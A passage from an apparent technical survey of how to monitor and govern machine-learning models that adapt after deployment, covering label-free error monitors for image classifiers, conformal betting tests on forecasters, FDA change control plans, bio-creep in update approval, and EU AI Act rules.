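With noisy images, the assumption holds because 12 is less than 8 + 10. The estimate of 37% is a valid lower bound because it is below the true 43%, and it is high enough to raise an alarm once the margin has shrunk. The overcautious model has become less certain but no less accurate. For this model, the assumption fails because 30 is more than 8 + 2, so the monitor would raise a false alarm even though the model has improved.

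The overconfident model easily satisfies the assumption, yet the monitor would raise no alarm while more than half the predictions were wrong. The assumption protects only against false alarms. To detect real failures, the monitor also needs a proxy that flags most of the mistakes.

Amoukou and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the share of flagged but right predictions does not rise at all. Even the noisy images would violate it, since 12 is more than 8.

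### Recalibrating after every update

TENT pushes a model towards overconfidence because its objective is to lower uncertainty. If wrong predictions typically had an uncertainty above 0.4 at release and TENT has since lowered it to 0.15, a threshold of 0.4 would flag almost nothing.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after each update. The monitor keeps the 1,000 labelled images and follows these steps for every batch.

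1. The adaptation method updates the model.
2. The monitor runs the updated model on the labelled images and records which predictions are wrong and how uncertain each one is.
3. It picks the threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. The measure is the F1 score, 2a / (2a + b + c), where a counts the flagged and wrong predictions, b those flagged but right, and c those not flagged but wrong. The "before release" column scores 28/42, or 0.67.
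4. It applies this threshold to the new, unlabelled batch, counts the flagged predictions and updates the lower bound.
5. If the alarm rule is satisfied, adaptation ends. Otherwise the model's predictions for the batch go out.

Engineers could then restore the original model or take the system out of use and retrain it. The upper bound U stays fixed throughout, so the standard does not loosen if the model gets worse.

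Running 1,000 labelled images for every batch of 32 means processing about 31 extra images for each one in the batch. When Schirmer and colleagues used only 100 labelled images, the alarm came slightly later under a gradual change and at nearly the same time otherwise. They also suggest recalibrating less often.

### Photographs, yearbooks and satellite images

The main experiment combined four adaptation methods with four image streams. TENT, SAR (Niu and colleagues' method) and SHOT update the normalisation layers, while CoTTA updates the whole model. The tolerance was 5 percentage points. Each test ran 20 times with different samples and orders.

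| Images | Change since training | Error rate above the limit? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | None | No | Silent |
| ImageNet-C, strongest noise | Sudden and severe | Yes | Alarm in under 25 batches |
| Yearbook portraits | Trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Yes | Alarm |
| Satellite images | Trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No, though it rose steadily | Silent |

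With batches of 32 images, the alarm for strong noise came within 800 images, whichever adaptation method was used. The yearbook task was to classify American high school students by gender, and the satellite task was to classify land use into 62 kinds.

Simpler monitors did worse. One put the average uncertainty directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. It missed the decline on the yearbook portraits with every adaptation method and raised a false alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs with CoTTA. Amoukou and colleagues' bound, which they did not design for changing models, raised the same false alarm and often missed the severe noise.

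In another test, Schirmer and colleagues increased the noise gradually. TENT kept the error rate within the limit for longer, but the rate eventually exceeded it. The bound computed without labels stayed close to the one that used every label, so the lack of labels added little delay in this test.

They also used the labels to check the assumption. It held most of the time, apart from small violations early in some runs. The only lasting violation was with the original, unadapted model under severe noise. The monitor recalibrates its threshold only after a model update, so the threshold for this model never changed. The method therefore suits adapting models better than fixed ones.

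### Detecting a collapse

A collapse is a hard test for this monitor because the monitor relies on the failing model's own uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused one by running TENT on slightly noisy images with a learning rate of 0.1, compared with the 0.00025 that Wang and colleagues had used on ImageNet. After a few updates, the model put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the monitor raised no alarm. The test used a tolerance of 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm.

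The labelled images probably explain this success. A model that gives the same answer for every image is wrong on about 999 of every 1,000 ImageNet photographs, including the labelled ones. The best threshold then flags almost everything, and the monitor's estimate rises sharply. In effect, the recalibration repeats the release test after every update, as the insurance office could have done every night. This works when the model fails on old and new images alike. A model that still classified the old images well but made confident mistakes on the new ones would be much harder to detect.

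The experiment also covers only a sudden collapse near the start of operation. A slower collapse after months of good results would have to raise a running average that already includes those months.

Uncertainty failed as a proxy for prediction errors with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the classifier's last layer, which holds a typical pattern, or prototype, for each class. Both methods rescale the prototypes at every step, which at first makes the uncertainty nearly the same for all images. As a result, the monitor could not separate right predictions from wrong ones, and it missed severe noise. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest prototype gave a much better bound. Engineers who change the adaptation method therefore have to check the proxy again, even if the classifier and the images stay the same.

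That check needs labels from the new conditions. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their key assumption without such labels, and they call for ways to detect likely violations. The 20% limit on false alarms depends on this assumption. The mathematics also requires independent images, and successive frames from one camera are not independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that a monitor that uses the learner's own errors can lose its guarantee for a related reason.

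### Bounding the risk with a few labels

A few labels can replace the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled images, and the true labels correct its bias.

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 20% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, it disagrees on 22% but is wrong on 30%. The second model therefore understates the error rate by 8 points, and adding them to 20% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is. A bad second model only makes the estimate noisier, and the software can then give that model less weight.

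In a test with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never raised one, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the classifier was fixed. Most of the benefit came from having any true labels, since adding provisional labels brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues leave test-time adaptation to future work. Their method should carry over if each label is used to test the version of the model that was running at the time, before the model learns from that label.

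All these monitors use a lower bound on the risk, so an alarm is strong evidence that the system is failing, but the system may also be failing when there is no alarm. Performance assurance needs an upper bound, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates by asking people to label images drawn at random from a recent window. It requests more labels when there are signs of drift and the budget allows. If people find 10 errors in 100 random images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate in the window below about 22%, with 95% confidence. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, the bound would be about 14%. Repeated checks need wider margins. Using a recent window also avoids the slow running average. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies how to choose which inputs to label in order to detect a lasting change sooner on a limited budget.

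A system can also use labels to decide whether to use an adaptation at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, describe PORTAL, which keeps the original model as a fallback alongside the adapted ones and uses a few labels from each batch to choose between them. In one test the images arrived grouped by class, which distorted the averages in the normalisation layers. The adapted model was right on 22.58% of the images, compared with 50.88% for the original model and 51.28% for PORTAL.

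PORTAL also lost some of the benefit when adaptation helped. On ImageNet-C, always using the adapted model improved accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, while choosing batch by batch improved it by 0.59 points.

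## A forecaster whose monitor reads the learner's own errors

A monitor for an image classifier has few labels or none, but a forecaster gets its labels by waiting. If it predicts tomorrow's electricity use, tomorrow's meter readings are the correct answers. The forecaster's errors can then be used both to correct it and to detect problems. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Weijia Han and colleagues found that a monitor built this way can lose its statistical guarantee, and that its response to an alarm can make the forecasts much worse.

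The experiments used three large forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, with their weights frozen. Each model takes the last 96 values of a series and predicts the next 96. The five public series cover weather, electricity use, road traffic and, in two cases, the oil temperature of electricity transformers. All the learning happens in a small Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate as measurements arrive.

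1. For each of the 96 positions, the filter multiplies the model's forecast by a slope and adds an intercept. It starts with slopes of 1 and intercepts of 0, which leave the forecast unchanged.
2. When the true values arrive, the software squares each of the 96 errors, divides it by the squared error the filter expected, and adds up the results. This sum is the *score*. It averages 96 if the filter judges its own errors correctly.
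3. The monitor compares the score with the previous 250 and raises an alarm if recent scores are suspiciously high.
4. The filter adjusts its slopes and intercepts to reduce the same errors. After an alarm it learns faster for 50 steps, because the designers assume that conditions have changed.

### A bet that the order matters

The monitor is based on a *conformal test martingale*, which tests whether the scores are *exchangeable*. Scores are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, as with shuffled cards. If the forecasts get worse, later scores tend to be higher, so some orders are more likely than others.

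The p-value of each new score is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If the new score is the fifth highest of 100, its p-value is about 0.05. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will be low. One possible bet multiplies the wealth at each step by

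0.5 / √p.

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. The monitor averages the results of 19 such bets, some bolder than others. The bettor must use only the p-values, because a game that is fair under exchangeability can never accumulate evidence if the bettor uses the full data (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

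By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability of ever reaching a wealth of c in a fair game without debt is at most 1/c. A threshold of 1/0.05 = 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%. Like the confidence sequences used for image classifiers, this limit applies for as long as the monitor runs.

### Why overlapping forecasts break the guarantee

The forecaster makes a new forecast at every step, so two consecutive forecasts have 95 of their 96 target values in common. Each score drops one squared error from the previous sum and adds one. If the forecasts are as good as possible and the remaining errors are independent noise, the correlation between two scores k steps apart is

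(96 − k) / 96,

and it is zero from 96 steps onwards. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99.

One unlucky stretch of noise therefore keeps the score high for many steps, and the bettor wins at each one. Suppose the score stays in the top 5% for four steps. Each step multiplies the wealth by at least 0.5/√0.05, or 2.24, so the four together multiply it by at least 25, which is enough to raise an alarm from a wealth of 1. The chance of four scores in a row being this high would be 1 in 160,000 if they were independent, but when scores overlap, the first high score is usually followed by three more.

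Han and colleagues isolated this effect in runs of 20,000 steps on artificial data, changing only whether neighbouring forecasts shared label noise. The table shows how many of 60 runs reached the threshold. It gives a range because they broke ties at random and repeated the calculation with different random numbers. Under exchangeability, the expected number is at most 3.

| Scorer | Fresh noise for every forecast | Shared noise |
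|---|---|---|
| Knows the true forecast | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
| Learning filter | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

The monitor can avoid the overlap by using only every 96th forecast. This provably restores the guarantee for the scorer that knows the truth, but the proof does not extend to the learning filter, whose slopes and intercepts carry information from all earlier labels into each new score. In the experiment, only 0.3% of the learning filter's spaced sequences crossed the threshold, but that low rate is not guaranteed. Spacing also leaves the monitor with far less evidence, since hourly data yields only one score every four days.

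Learning can cause alarms even when the errors are independent. In another simulation, where the true relation between forecasts and labels never changed, the monitor raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of 60 runs. The filter was still estimating the size of the noise, and its average score rose slowly from about 90 to 96 as the estimate settled, so each new score was higher than most of the older ones. The monitor raised no alarms when the filter had 2,000 steps to settle before monitoring began, instead of 500.

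### Alarms on real series

The proofs show that overlap breaks exchangeability even for a perfect scorer, and that spacing restores it for that scorer. The evidence on how often a monitor will raise an alarm on real data comes from the five series, since the proofs do not cover this.

The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs on series that the researchers had not corrupted. These runs combined three versions of the learner and its monitor with three forecasting models, five series and three sets of random numbers, so they amount to far fewer than 135 independent tests.

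This monitor had no formal guarantee because it reset its wealth after each alarm and compared each score only with the previous 250. Han and colleagues therefore replayed the standard version on saved scores. It crossed the threshold in all 180 runs, whereas at most 9 crossings would be expected if the scores were exchangeable. When they raised the threshold from 20 to a million, it still crossed in all 90 runs they checked.

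Weather and traffic have seasons and unusual days, so a series can change even without added corruption, and some alarms may mark real changes. However, the results show that the scores were not exchangeable, so the 5% limit did not apply. An alarm that goes off in every run also gives an operator little reason to act.

Much of the problem existed before any learning, since the frozen models' errors triggered the textbook monitor in all 45 runs. When the researchers took every 96th score from the learning filter's saved runs, 3% to 4% of the sequences crossed the threshold, compared with 63% to 67% of equally long sequences of consecutive scores.

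### A change that the learner hides

The researchers also shifted the labels by a constant amount from a point 60% of the way through each test. The frozen model's score rose to 14 to 17 times normal and was still there 2,000 steps later. On the four series other than weather, the learning filter's score averaged 1.6 to 5.5 times normal over the first 96 steps, then 0.2 to 1.2 times normal over the next 96. A monitor that read only every 96th score from the learning filter would have recorded at most one high value.

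A related betting test, which restarts after each alarm, detected the shift in the frozen copy's errors within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but never detected it in the learning filter's errors. The test raised no alarm over the same period when there was no shift. The frozen copy is the better reference for detecting a change because it cannot adapt to the change and erase the evidence. However, its errors depend on one another, so the test still has no proven false-alarm rate.

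But a change in the data may not harm the system. On the same four series, the learning filter's error after the shift was only 16% to 73% of the frozen model's under realistic feedback. The filter had adapted correctly if the shift was real, but had learned a fault if the shift came from a faulty sensor. The frozen model's errors would look the same in both cases.

The absence of an alarm from a betting test is weak evidence that nothing has changed, even when the model is fixed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes changes that break exchangeability but leave the p-values evenly spread, so no bet on those p-values can reveal the change.

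### When the response does the damage

After an alarm, the filter multiplies its uncertainty about the slopes and intercepts by four, so new errors move them further. The F-15's limiter, by contrast, signaled the neural network to stop learning when it intervened. Faster learning can help if conditions have changed for good, but it is dangerous if the next errors come from a brief disturbance.

The weather series contains such a disturbance. With TimesFM 2.5, the filter's average squared error over the test was 0.36 without the monitor and between 2.6 and 3.1 with it. With the other two models, the monitored filter's error grew to more than 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast, and the software stopped the run. Across all series and types of corruption, 60 of 450 monitored runs were stopped this way, compared with none of the unmonitored runs. Removing only the fourfold increase in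 uncertainty from the response reduced the number of stopped runs to 1.

In these runs, the filter received all 96 future values as soon as it had made a forecast, which is impossible in real use. With a realistic delay of 96 steps, only 2 of 450 monitored runs failed. But the monitored filter still forecast the weather worse than the unmonitored one in all 20 repetitions with each model.

The unrealistic feedback also made the filter itself look useful. The next table compares the unmonitored filter with the frozen models on 15 combinations of model and series.

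| When the filter gets its labels | Filter beats frozen model | Median change in error |
|---|---|---|
| All 96 at once, before they exist | 12 of 15 | 25% lower |
| Each value as it arrives | 1 of 15 | 34% higher |
| All 96 after a delay of 96 steps | 0 of 15 | 60% higher |

The frozen model won 29 of 30 comparisons under the two kinds of feedback that are possible in practice, partly because the filter forgot old data too quickly. When the filter's memory was fixed at about 1,000 steps, the median loss under delayed feedback fell from 60% to 5%.

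This result does not hold for every adaptation method. ORCA, a different method for correcting forecasts, beat the frozen model in all 12 comparisons outside the weather series, under the same delay. Its errors still triggered the textbook monitor in all 45 runs, so using a better learner did not fix the monitor's problem.

Han and colleagues then tried two gentler responses, both triggered by alarms based on the frozen model's errors. One paused the filter's learning for 480 steps, and the other also used the frozen model's forecasts during that time. The table gives the median error under delayed feedback, as a multiple of the unmonitored filter's error.

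| Response | Temporary corruption of 5% of the labels | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Switch to the frozen model | 0.70 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model helps when the labels are corrupted but hurts when the change is real. The alarm does not distinguish between these cases, so the operator cannot tell from it whether to switch.

Another option, which needs no alarm, is to blend the two forecasts, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller errors. A standard result guarantees that the blend's total error stays close to the better forecaster's, whatever the order of the data, as long as errors stay within a set range. With delayed feedback, the blend's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's and at worst 17.7% higher. The blend still relies on correct labels, so lasting label corruption makes its weights unreliable.

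### Betting tests in other adaptive systems

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a betting test to control how an image classifier adapts. Their method, POEM, stores the distribution of the original model's entropy on ordinary images. For each new image, it finds the adapted model's entropy and its position u in that distribution. If u is 0.9, the entropy is higher than 90% of the original values. The bettor's wealth then changes by the factor

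1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε is positive if recent entropies have been too high and negative if they have been too low. The bet also sets a target for the model, at position

½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u.

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the wealth grows by 40% and the target is 0.855, so the update moves the model's entropy slightly back towards normal. When the images are ordinary, ε stays near zero and the model hardly changes. TENT, in contrast, always lowers entropy. On ImageNet-C's most severely damaged images, one classifier was right 51.7% of the time without adaptation, 62.2% with TENT and 67.4% with POEM.

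POEM uses no labels, so the argument about overlapping labels does not apply to it. However, the learner could still hide a change, because POEM's updates are designed to make the entropies look normal again, which also stops the bettor from winning. If the test raises no alarm, the model is about as confident as before, but it could be wrong. The guarantee also requires more than unchanged images, because it concerns entropies from a model that keeps changing. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies could trigger needless adaptation.

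POEM also depends on a stored estimate of the original distribution, and a small error in that estimate gives the bettor a small, steady advantage. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares every new score with the same 500 stored scores. The paper calls the false-alarm limit "nominal" because there is no proof that the limit holds when the same reference set is reused.

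*WATCH*, by Drew Prinster, Xing Han and colleagues (2025), addresses a different weakness of betting tests: they raise alarms about harmless changes in the inputs. Suppose a hospital's model predicts sepsis, and young patients become twice as common. WATCH counts each stored score from a young patient twice when it calculates the p-value. A second betting test monitors only the inputs and determines when this reweighting should start. If the main test still raises an alarm, either the inputs have changed too much to correct for or the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

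In an experiment on medical spending data, when the mix of people changed without making the predictions less reliable, an ordinary betting test raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH took about 116 observations to detect it, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method of tracking risk. Faster tests may be possible, since *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing tests of this kind are not optimal.

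The criticism of overlapping labels applies directly to WATCH if it monitors such a forecaster. Its guarantee allows the mix of inputs to change but still assumes independent observations. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem because earlier versions left out the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Overlapping scores violate this condition because each one depends most on the score just before it.

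When Han and colleagues replayed WATCH on their saved scores, it crossed the threshold in all 180 runs, and in 141 of them before the reweighting had started. They chose the 12 features that described the inputs, so another version of WATCH might behave differently. But reweighting the inputs cannot remove the overlap between the labels.

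## Medical software that is permitted to change after approval

The filter that corrected Han and colleagues' forecasts changed at every step without anyone's approval, but makers of medical software rarely have that freedom. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews programs that read scans or warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. According to *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, the FDA calls an algorithm *locked* if it does not change and always gives the same result for the same input. An *adaptive* algorithm can change as it learns from use, so the same scan might get a different reading next month.

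A manufacturer can also retrain a locked algorithm and release the result as a new version. Each version is still locked, and a person decides when to replace it.

The FDA's rules suit products that stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission for later changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) reports that this made updates slow and expensive, so hospitals went on using obsolete models. It cites a finding that manufacturers had reported updating only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices with new data.

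### The predetermined change control plan

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device itself, by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts of a plan that the December 2024 edition describes in detail.

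1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific, testable changes. It states how often they will happen, whether every hospital gets the same version, and whether a person releases each change or software installs it automatically.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
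3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that meets this condition. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

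A plan is a prescription in Onnes's sense, but it governs changes to the system as well as its performance. It can cover automatic updates, and the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for them. The agency calls automatic updates an evolving area and asks manufacturers to discuss them with it early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give a device general permission to learn on its own.

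### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72% of the plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

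Having an authorised change plan does not mean that a device updates itself. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026 and describes devices on the market as generally locked. Even a change within an authorised plan must go through controlled validation.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a locked device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under its authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also compared the two versions' performance in subgroups of patients and made sure that no patient's data appeared in both training and testing.

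### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

A device can get worse over a series of updates even if each update passes a reasonable test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Drug researchers call it *bio-creep*. A drug trial may aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, small losses can accumulate.

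Feng and colleagues define an acceptable update in a similar way. For each performance measure m, such as sensitivity, the designers choose a margin ε. The new version must satisfy

m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε

on every measure, and it must be better than the old version on at least one. The margin permits useful trades, such as catching many more strokes at the cost of a few extra false alarms.

Suppose a device starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the margin is 5 percentage points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

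| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | Yes | No |

After eight updates, the device misses 250 of every 1,000 patients with the disease and raises false alarms for 250 of every 1,000 healthy people, instead of 200 in each case. Larger test samples would not prevent this decline, because it comes from moving the reference and happens even if every test measures performance perfectly.

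Comparing each version with the original as well, as the FDA recommends, would stop this decline at version 2, but it might not protect later improvements. If a device started at 70% on both measures and improved to 80%, fourteen updates of the same kind could lower it to 71.25%. Each version would still be acceptable compared with both the original and the version before it.

### Spending an error budget

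Feng and colleagues therefore compare a new version with every version approved so far. They also limit how often bad versions are approved by chance, because a manufacturer can propose software updates much more often than new drugs. Their first policy, BAC ("bad approval count"), keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a budget. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2, and the window covered the current period and the previous 15.

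1. The manufacturer proposes a version, and the policy gives its tests a share of the budget. This share is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly approving the version. If one version arrives each month and all get equal shares, 16 versions have to share 0.2, so each gets 1.25%.
2. The software compares the new version with the approved ones on new patient data, starting with the oldest. It stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full 1.25%, because a bad version gets approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail.
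3. If the data are inconclusive, the software repeats the comparisons as more patients arrive, up to a deadline. The repeated checks also have to share the 1.25%.
4. Once the tests have moved out of the window, their share returns to the budget.

With an endless window, the policy would never regain any of the error allowance it had used, so it would eventually have almost none left. A very short window would permit too many mistakes over the years.

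The second policy, BABR, also rewards proven progress. An approved version becomes a *benchmark* if tests show that it is no worse than the previous benchmark on any measure and better on at least one. One new benchmark in the window can double the budget to 0.4, and two can triple it to 0.6. Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

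### What the simulations found

The simulations compared these policies with simpler ones over 50 runs of each setting, with a margin of 5 points. In one setting, the proposed versions gradually got worse over 200 periods, as in the example above. In another, which lasted 100 periods, they improved for the first 15 and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average final sensitivity of the approved version. Specificity followed the same pattern.

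| Policy | Test for a new version | Gradual decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | None | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Baseline | Against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | Against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Against all approved versions, with a budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, with a budget that can grow | 77.7% | 79.9% |

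Reset allowed bio-creep in the first setting, losing about 7 points over roughly nine updates. Baseline prevented bio-creep in that setting but did badly in the second, where the first version was so poor that versions much worse than the current one could still beat the first. Only BAC and BABR did well in both settings.

This protection delayed good updates. In a third setting, the manufacturer kept retraining a model on more data, and nearly all policies reached about 95% sensitivity by the end. But average sensitivity over the 40 periods was 92.2% when every update went through untested, 84.0% with Reset and 82.5% with BAC. Most of the loss came from waiting for evidence, and the stricter error control added little.

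The guarantees assume that the ranking of versions stays fairly constant. When Feng and colleagues made performance rise and fall over time, some bad versions looked better when tested. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the device would have had 77.3% without any updates. The run ended at a low point for BAC, but its average over the whole run was also lower, at 68.7% compared with 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness by designing approval policies for changing patient populations.

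Feng and colleagues also conclude that none of their automatic policies can control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### A verdict on the new version and an alarm about the old one

Approval policies govern the release of new versions, but a hospital also needs to know whether the version in use is still safe. AEGIS, software by Afdideh and colleagues, checks the two separately. After each retraining, it classifies the new version as approve, conditional approval, clinical review or reject. It can also raise an alarm about the released version.

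In the main test, researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first rounds used ordinary data from one hospital. The researchers constructed later rounds to trigger each kind of decision.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | New version | Alarm about released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original training data | 72.3% | 93.3% | Approve | No |
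| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Training data mixed with another hospital's | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve | No |
| 10 | Corrupted records and labels | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject | Yes |

Round 10 has the most dangerous combination, a failing released version and no safe replacement. In round 8, the alarm was a reason to install the new version sooner. A monitor that gives only a single verdict could not have distinguished the two rounds.

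In round 7, the software sent the new version to clinicians because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below a fixed reference, the first model's 72.3%. A fixed reference can expose bio-creep, but the software approved the next version even though its sensitivity was lower still. It also approved round 9's version, although false alarms had risen from 6.7% of patients without sepsis to 14.4%. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative, and these results show how much the software's decisions depend on them.

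The researchers designed the later rounds to produce particular decisions, so those rounds test the software's logic more than its ability to detect real problems. In a separate test on unaltered data from two hospitals, the drift detector raised no false alarms on patients from the first hospital and flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the second. But it compares only the inputs, so it would miss a change in the relation between symptoms and sepsis.

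### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

All these approval tests need correct labels, but a medical warning can change the outcome used to label it. If a score predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the records show a warning followed by no emergency, which a simple monitor would count as a false alarm. Feng and colleagues noticed this problem in a blood test for cancer, where the result affects what patients and doctors do next, so the correct answer may be impossible to measure.

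The invented figures below show how treatment can hide a decline. In both cases the score flags 100 patients.

| | Accurate score, staff treat most alerts | Worse score, staff treat fewer alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 40 | 30 |
| Emergencies that treatment prevents | 20 | 10 |
| Emergencies in the records | 20 | 20 |

The monitor records 20 emergencies per 100 alerts in both cases, although the score has become less accurate and staff are preventing fewer emergencies. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If treatment improved until it prevented 35 of the 40 emergencies, the monitor would record only 5, and an excellent score would appear to have failed.

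Treatment also distorts comparisons between versions. Suppose a hospital runs a new version in the background without showing its warnings to anyone. Each version flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and the two groups of 40 have 20 patients in common. Staff treat the patients that the old version flagged and prevent half of their emergencies. In the records, the old version then has 20 correct warnings. The new one has 30, made up of 10 from the shared group and all 20 from the patients nobody treated. The new version looks 50% better when it is no better, and an approval policy might make it the new benchmark.

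Retraining on the distorted records can then harm patients. In the first column of the table, patients with a 40% risk appear in the records with a 20% risk, because treatment prevented half of the emergencies. A model that learns from these records may stop warning about such patients, and staff who rely on it may stop giving them that treatment.

One possible remedy is to check the scores only against the outcomes of untreated patients, which the warning did not change. Because these patients mostly have low scores, their overall results are weak evidence of how accurate the scores are for treated patients. In 2022, Jean Feng and other researchers proposed comparing predictions with outcomes among untreated patients with similar characteristics or scores. For example, if 80 untreated patients had scores of about 35% and about 28 of them deteriorated, the scores are still accurate for that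 group.

This works if, within each group, the decision to treat does not depend on anything else that predicts the outcome. It fails if nurses treat the patients who look sickest, because the untreated patients are then healthier than expected from their scores. A monitor can still detect a change over time if nurses keep choosing patients in the same way. The method has the least evidence about the highest scores, since staff treat nearly all of those patients. It also takes longer to discover that the score has become unreliable when staff trust it more.

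Official incident reports do not capture gradual decline in an AI device's performance, because this does not count as an adverse event and manufacturers have no incident to report. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis by Babic and others of 943 reports about AI devices in an FDA database.

### European rules for systems that continue to learn

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this kind of feedback. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. A warning score that learns from outcomes its own warnings have changed is a clear example, and so is the insurance office's letter-sorting program.

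Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a *substantial modification* of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules before sale. Changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be.

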